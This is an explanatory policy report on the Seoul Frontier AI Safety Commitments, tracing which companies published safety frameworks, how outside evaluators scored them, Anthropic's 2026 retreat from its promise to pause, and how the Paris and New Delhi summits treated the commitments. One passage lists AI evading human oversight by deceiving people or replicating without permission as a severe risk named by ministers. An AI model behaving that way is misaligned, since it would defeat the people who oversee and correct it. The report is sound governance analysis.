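# How the Seoul AI safety commitments fared at the Paris and New Delhi summits

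## What the companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen AI companies made a set of voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most advanced models, by the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. Four more companies joined in February 2025. The summit after Paris took place in New Delhi in February 2026.

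### From Bletchley to Seoul

The summit series began at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives and academics, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that hawks in the governing Conservative Party opposed inviting China, while Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China attended and endorsed the summit's declaration, alongside the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union.

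*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. The governments at the summit were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but the governments themselves promised little more than continued cooperation and national policies, which they expected to differ.

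On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) that evaluators should test frontier models for harmful capabilities both before and after release. The group included ten countries, the EU and leading developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Participants only "recognised the importance" of working together, and governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, citing Politico, reported that four major developers had agreed to open their models to the AI Safety Institute, the state testing body that Britain launched at Bletchley, but that by late April 2024 three of them had still not given it the agreed access before release.

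The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024 and produced several texts that are easy to confuse. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the governments' texts, which are a Seoul Declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, an annex on safety science, and a Ministerial Statement by 27 countries and the EU. China's representatives attended in person, but China signed neither the declaration nor the statement. Besides the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments" from here on), fourteen companies issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), a broader text on responsible development, innovation and fair access that contains no thresholds and no promise to halt anything. Eight companies signed both.

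The leaders' declaration is only loosely tied to the Seoul commitments. The leaders only "note" the commitments, but they "welcome" their own annex on safety science one paragraph later. No government took on a duty to supervise the companies' promises.

### Who signed

The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, listed the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China.

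On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.ai from China had joined the commitments. This raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose app had just caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price, was not among them. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), seventeen Chinese developers had by then made a similar set of voluntary commitments at home.

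### The eight paragraphs

The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists only one update since publication, the addition of names on 7 February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, copied the commitments in September 2024 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), and the wording in its copy should therefore still be current. The text has eight numbered paragraphs. The first five cover risk management, the sixth covers accountability inside the company, and the last two cover openness to outsiders.

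Under paragraph I, companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, how well their safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluators.

Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless it takes adequate measures, and monitors how close its models come to them. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, explain how they chose their thresholds, and give specific examples of situations they would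 find intolerable.

In paragraph III the companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within those thresholds. Examples are changing how a model behaves and guarding against theft of its weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

Under Paragraph IV, companies must set out in advance what they would do if a model reached or passed a threshold, including a process for developing and deploying it further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring its risk below the threshold. This halt clause covers development as well as release. At the end of the summit, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, described the companies' task as setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release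 their models", without mentioning development.

In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out paragraphs I to IV. In paragraph VI, they promise to follow paragraphs I to V and to assign the staff and resources needed, so they are committed to taking action as well as producing documents.

In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about implementation. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would give away commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Finally, in paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their risks, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company could apparently satisfy this paragraph by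 explaining that no outsider takes part.

### If-then commitments

Paragraphs II to IV have the structure of what specialists call an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defined it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) as a developer's commitment to have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the mitigations need more time.

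In his worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model must release it only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

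It is hard to tell whether a model is near the tripwire because nobody can run the real experiment. Testers mostly set easier tasks instead, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would be one. A careful developer therefore leaves a buffer and acts when tests suggest that the model is getting close to the tripwire.

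Part of the attraction is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can accept the same commitment. Most of its obligations apply only if the capability appears. In 2024, whether it would appear still looked like a question for later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that during 2025, however, several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold.

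Karnofsky's example specifies both the capability and the response. At Seoul, the companies agreed only on the form of the commitment, and each was to specify the capability and the response for itself.

### Three promises in one text

The signatories promised to publish a framework, to include certain things in it, and to follow a halt clause. A company could keep one of these promises and break another. Fortune (2024) reported the outcome as a "so-called kill switch", which describes only the halt clause.

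The promise to publish is the easiest to check. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. A company that had published nothing by then had broken its promise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of the twenty signatories with a published framework by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The late signatories are an awkward case, because they accepted a deadline three days away.

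A framework could appear on time and still lack the promised contents. It might set no thresholds, or set them so vaguely that nobody could say whether a model had crossed one. It might also omit the reasons for its thresholds, any examples, or what the company would do after a breach. Outsiders can judge these gaps by reading the document, although they will disagree about how much detail is enough.

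A company would break the promise to act by skipping the risk assessments, or by releasing or further developing a model that its own assessment had placed above the threshold after mitigation. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, because the company keeps the test results and its reasoning internal. They also can't tell whether a company has kept the promise from the fact that it has never stopped a model. Its models may never have come near its thresholds, or it may have set the thresholds where no model was likely to reach them.

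### What the companies kept in their own hands

Because each company sets its own thresholds, two companies with equally dangerous models could make opposite decisions and both keep their commitments. Home governments may advise on thresholds but cannot veto them. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. It qualifies assessment before and during training, the use of outside evaluations, and the role of home governments both in setting thresholds and in receiving confidential details.

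The companies also said their approaches "may evolve", given the state of the science, provided that they make the changes public and give reasons. A silent change would therefore be a breach, but how much a company may change openly is open to argument. On a generous reading, the provision covers everything in paragraphs I to VIII, including the halt clause, so a company could drop its promise to halt as long as it explained why. On a stricter reading, it covers only approaches to meeting three stated outcomes, one of which is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A company could then change its methods but not abandon the outcomes. The stricter reading seems closer to the purpose of the text, but the wording does not rule out the generous one, and the question became practical when Anthropic revised its framework in 2026.

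The commitments do not assign anyone to check compliance, set a reporting schedule or specify any consequence for failure. Fortune pointed out at the time that the agreement was not legally binding and did not apply to competitors that had not signed.

Some of this looseness is defensible, because methods for testing dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024 and a fixed threshold might have become outdated. Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in law and technology at the University of Toronto, praised the flexibility in the press release that named the signatories. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That would put pressure on companies, but only if they publish enough for the public to judge. Immature science explains the open thresholds better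 than it explains the lack of an inspector.

### What governments said they would do

Ministers at Seoul gave themselves a related task, which the British government described in stronger terms than they had used. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI. In the Ministerial Statement, they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The ministers did not call the thresholds shared, and a government that offered a proposal would have done what it said even if the others declined it.

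The ministers were more concrete about what might count as severe. They named the ability to give non-state actors meaningful help to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. If governments had turned these into agreed thresholds, companies would have had an outside standard for their own, since under paragraph II company thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined.

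Some who welcomed the Seoul commitments saw them as a step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, praised the promise to halt dangerous models. He added that "this voluntary commitment will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the signatory xAI, said that the commitments helped to lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Several participants at Bletchley had already suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access for testing. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

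## Whether the companies kept their promise

### Who published a framework

The companies' deadline to publish was 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced the results of a tracker that graded the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades cover each written policy and, where there was evidence, how the company had carried it out. They are one group's opinion, but most of the documents they are based on are public.

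Six of the sixteen companies had no framework for severe risks, so at least four of the ten that failed, including Meta and xAI, had published one. The Midas Project's announcement did not list these companies' failings, but their documents suggest some. xAI had only a draft. Meta released its framework a week before the deadline, but promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", which lets the company cite cost as a reason for doing less.

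In December 2025, METR counted twelve signatories with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the other eight. Six of them (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither document as the kind of framework the companies promised.

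Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, so signing them prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks.

Little had changed by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, recorded that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers of the riskiest models supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have submitted one, but that would not satisfy a promise to publish. Some of the other companies without a published framework could argue that they build nothing near the frontier. That argument is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which the institute counts among the nine leading developers it grades.

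### The Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) is among the twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Chinese pledge. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. A July 2025 update added a promise to examine misuse "in frontier fields" more closely, and five more companies signed.

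Zhipu is one of the companies behind the domestic pledge. The wording that Zhang and colleagues quote does not require companies to publish thresholds or hold back a dangerous model, and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed the pledge as "generic". Chinese law requires a security assessment before a public release, but these assessments mostly cover content and ordinary security rather than catastrophic risks.

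The closest Chinese equivalent of a Seoul framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which did not sign at Seoul. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for other developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release. Zhipu's silence need not mean indifference, since its chief executive signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed that letter.

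### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed test of the frameworks' contents comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, using a standard taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

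Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks against the standards of nuclear power are not very surprising in a young industry. The gap between the median and 51% is harder to excuse, because a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve companies' published frameworks.

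The weakest area was risk analysis, which includes thresholds. Even a company that copied all its peers would score only 28% there. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. At Seoul, the companies had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

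METR's review of the same twelve frameworks was more favorable because it checked only whether each element was present. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. According to METR's table, only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three, and Cohere had none. So in December 2025, six of the twenty signatories had a framework with the full if-then structure of the Seoul text.

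Both exercises assess companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. A company could still score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high for any dangerous model to reach, while a careful company that documented little would score badly. SaferAI's figures also cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the largest change to any of the frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave newer evidence to a panel of seven outside experts. The panel graded the companies' safety frameworks, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. The reviewers found fuller documents than before, but few measurable thresholds. Where companies give figures for the harm they mean to prevent, the figures differ widely. OpenAI counts harm as severe if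 it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI sets its threshold at a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The panel also asked who could stop a release. A promise to halt is much weaker if nobody at the company is responsible for acting on it. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether any group could halt a deployment against executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure for deciding what to do with a model that crosses a threshold.

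### Evidence about conduct

There is much less evidence on whether companies act on these documents, but an older set of promises gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the US government, most of them in 2023. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024.

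The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since companies have good reason not to disclose their security measures. The 53% average doesn't show that companies kept the White House commitments better than the Seoul ones, because Wang and colleagues gave full marks for sufficient evidence that a company had done what it promised, whereas SaferAI judged how thorough the promises were. Governments announced both sets of commitments without setting up any way to check whether companies kept them.

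xAI provides one of the few cases in which outsiders could compare a document with what the company did. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose abilities in cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and it did so without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. xAI had undertaken to share such results. The final version of its framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. This sequence, which Stelling and colleagues record, does not prove a breach of the halt clause, because the clause permits a release if safeguards bring the risk down far enough. But when xAI released the model, nobody outside the company had the information to judge whether they did.

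### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic is hard to judge because it had the best marks on paper but openly withdrew its most demanding promise. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework any AI company published, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The second includes much stronger security against theft by states. Anthropic writes of the recommendations on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

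Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the new policy is meant for.

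In exchange, the company promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report describing the dangers of its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify them. If that explanation relies heavily on the risks that competitors are creating anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers an extremely capable model and has significant redactions.

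Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement on the same day. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The underlying problem was one of collective action, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development.

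Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting, and his 2024 account of if-then commitments had described the same difficulty with testing. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that another justification was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause.

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, kept it and used an escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly, and that the last option was the best. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still see a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious in a way that no Risk Report can.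 They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added disclosure.

When Anthropic signed at Seoul, its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Five months later it widened the exception to cover cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So even before 2026, its promise depended to some extent on what its competitors did.

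The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival was crossing a capability threshold, but the new one allows Anthropic to cross first. He agrees that a company that won't keep a promise should say so early, but argues that people had relied on this one and that Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to. He quotes one employee, Evan Hubinger, who told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also cites another critic, Oliver Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

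### Whether this breaks the halt clause

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's conduct has broken the halt clause. In February 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it kept its existing safeguards. However, its current commitments may not satisfy the clause, which contains no exception for competitors.

Anthropic's best defence is the provision that a company's approach "may evolve" if it is open about the changes and gives reasons. On a generous reading, Anthropic met the provision by publishing the new text, a log of changes and its reasons. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps risk below its thresholds but must stay committed to doing so, and version 3.0 changes that commitment.

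The company could also point out that signatories may define their thresholds by any relevant risk factor, so they might define intolerable risk relative to what rivals are doing. That is far from the ordinary meaning of "intolerable." The new policy allows Anthropic to go ahead when it judges the risk from the industry's models to be high, partly on the ground that its own contribution is small. The stricter reading therefore seems better, though nobody has the authority to rule on it. On that reading, Anthropic has given up part of the halt clause in writing, though there is no known case of it acting against the clause.

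Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. METR's index lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April 2026, 3.3 in May, and 3.4 as the current version. The Future of Life Institute included version 3.2 in its evidence and still recommended that Anthropic reverse the retreat.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies had made similar reservations earlier. Days before the Paris deadline, Google published a version of its framework warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 revision also allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board", but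 the dates suggest that the frameworks weakened more gradually, starting before version 3.0.

If these exceptions let each company relax its safeguards once a rival has done so, one careless release could allow all the others to relax theirs, even if they would have preferred to wait.

The institute also rated how fully companies had carried out their frameworks. It rated Anthropic and Meta highest, describing their frameworks as "substantially implemented", though for Anthropic it relied on the company's own survey answer. These ratings are compatible with the criticism of the companies' promises to pause, because a company can faithfully carry out a framework after removing its hardest promise.

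The table compares four signatories on the three promises. The percentages are scores from Stelling and colleagues, and for Anthropic they apply to the policy before version 3.0.

| Signatory | Published by the deadline | Promised contents | Halt clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2023 | In part (34%) | Gave up its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026, with public reasons |
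| Meta | Yes, a week before | In part (21%) | Promised in 2025 to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk; reviewers in 2026 found its promise weaker |
| IBM | No, only a summary of existing practices | No framework for severe risks | No published thresholds to test |
| Mistral | No, and still nothing by June 2026 | No framework | No published thresholds to test |

The last column makes the companies that did least look better. Outsiders could criticise Anthropic and Meta for weakening their promises because both had put them in writing. IBM and Mistral never published a threshold, so nobody can show that any of their models has crossed one.

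## What the Paris and New Delhi summits did with the commitments

The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, and ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risks ready by then. According to the Australian government's copy, France and India, which hosted the Paris and New Delhi summits, had both joined the ministerial statement that set this aim.

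### Paris: a line of acknowledgement

The French hosts planned some kind of review. The French presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* described the summit as an opportunity to "take stock" of major AI developers' voluntary safety and security commitments. This was one sentence in the description of "Trusted AI", one of five work tracks, alongside innovation and culture, the future of work, public-interest AI, and global governance. The kit did not mention the frameworks due that week or the shared thresholds. It listed the French developer Mistral among the world's top AI champions but did not mention that Mistral had signed at Seoul and still owed a framework.

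In the summit declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the endorsers commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they do not say which companies had kept them. In the same paragraph, they promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency. Neither promise deals with chemical and biological weapons or the loss of human oversight, the dangers that ministers had singled out at Seoul.

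The declaration also contains no thresholds or proposals for them. Ministers had only stated an ambition, so this did not break a promise, but the endorsers did not explain what had happened to the plan.

Leaders at Seoul had used the same verb, but there was nothing to review yet. By the Paris summit, leaders could read the frameworks that existed and ask about the missing ones.

None of the companies that had complied presented its framework at the event, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products. Discussion of safety took place at the side events, where Yoshua Bengio presented the first *International AI Safety Report*, published a week earlier. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed the companies' continued work on their frameworks but criticised the organisers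 for leaving the scientific report to a side event.

### The French case for a wider agenda

France had been preparing this shift in focus for months. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that France was giving frontier risks lower priority and promoting openness and innovation, apparently in part to oppose the American and British tendency to treat AI as a security problem.

The press kit gives three reasons. Only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. A few private companies were gaining control of a technology that other countries would depend on. Forecasts suggested that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. At the summit, founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI, for instance by sharing data and open models, and governments backed an observatory on AI's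 energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Private investors and companies had pledged another €150 billion, to which the European Commission added €50 billion.

French officials wrote in the kit that AI companies faced strict demands on paper but loose accountability in practice, because there were no competent institutions to check on them. They were describing international initiatives as a whole, but the Seoul commitments are a clear example. The endorsers reaffirmed their support for a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both under the United Nations, but did not propose an institution to check on companies.

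Australia endorsed the Paris statement, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that the text built on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a turn to "boosterism" at a summit that was meant to continue the work begun at Bletchley. The Australian description is true only in a limited sense, because the endorsers praised the earlier summits without taking up either task that was due.

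### Two refusals and two new names

The United Kingdom, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the United States, home to most of the signatories, did not endorse the declaration. These two countries had the closest ties to the commitments.

Their reasons differed. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". The Americans reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Neither government is reported to have complained about how the text treated the Seoul commitments, although the British objection at least implied that it did too little about serious dangers.

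Vice President J.D. Vance gave his first foreign address at the Paris summit. He argued that hasty legislation could kill AI, urged Europeans to be optimistic about the technology, and attacked the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection. He did not target voluntary commitments, but some people had welcomed the Seoul commitments as a step towards law, and the US government, which has authority over most of the signatories, was now campaigning against new AI laws.

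Other critics wanted more from the summit. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the text, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The French arguments are good reasons for a summit to discuss energy, jobs and access, but they don't really answer these critics or explain why hosts who had planned to take stock of the companies' commitments published no findings.

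Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, such institutes now test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and pay less attention to bias and freedom of speech. The institutes therefore kept working on severe risks under their new names.

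### New Delhi: "Secure and Trusted AI"

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000. The organisers arranged the work under three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, including one called "Safe and Trusted AI". The corresponding passage in the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

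The passage is two short paragraphs in the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). It begins by describing secure, trustworthy and robust AI as the foundation for public trust and for the greatest social and economic benefit. Security matters here mainly because it helps people adopt AI. The endorsers add that it remains important to understand the "potential security aspects" better, but they do not say what these are. The phrase could mean protecting AI systems from attackers, protecting countries from what AI makes possible, or both.

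The endorsers then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. The Seoul commitments would fit under voluntary measures, but the endorsers do not mention them or any earlier summit in the declaration.

In the second paragraph they recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a voluntary guidance note. Singh and colleagues report that the working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons". If this is the same project, as seems likely, its name no longer included "safety" by the time it appeared in the declaration. It could help governments that cannot afford their own testing institute, but the text does not connect it to the companies' frameworks.

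Officials did sometimes use the word "safety". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, spoke of placing "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*.

This time the United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. Singh and colleagues treat this as evidence that India had balanced very different approaches to AI. But the declaration requires little of anyone, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the American endorsement may show some openness to non-binding cooperation, even though the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

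### The new company commitments

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (the "New Delhi company commitments"). Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven: four Indian developers, plus Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven foreign companies had also signed at Seoul and had published safety frameworks.

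ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) describes the two commitments. First, companies will publish statistics on how people use their systems, either directly or through an international project. These statistics will be drawn from anonymised and aggregated data and are meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and education. Second, companies will test how well their systems work in a selection of languages and cultural settings, and will work with local partners on under-represented languages. The companies will choose the tools, benchmarks and systems themselves.

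In the Fortune article *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) calls these "a pair of safety commitments". That label is generous, because they deal with how people use AI and how well it works outside the main markets, rather than with severe harm, which the Seoul commitments addressed. A company could use its language tests to check whether its safeguards work as well in Tamil as in English, but the commitments, as reported, do not include this.

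The usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, just as the Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit. They will also be about as easy to check as the frameworks. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has published something, but each company decides what to include, and a few uninformative charts might be enough. The language tests have no reported deadline, and a company could apparently meet that commitment by testing one model in a handful of languages.

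Neither set of commitments includes a penalty, and in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw named nobody to oversee the New Delhi set. The Seoul text at least contained the halt clause. The New Delhi company commitments are much easier to keep, because a company can still release a model that performs very poorly in Tamil.

*World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, noted that the new commitments made "no overt mention" of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. The new commitments did not cancel the Seoul ones, so at least seven companies are now party to both. But those companies had no occasion at the summit to account for their older promises. Anthropic's new policy, which dropped its unilateral promise to pause, took effect five days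 after Vaishnaw's announcement. There is no sign that the timing was connected to the summit, but a review in New Delhi would have been an obvious place for governments to ask about the change.

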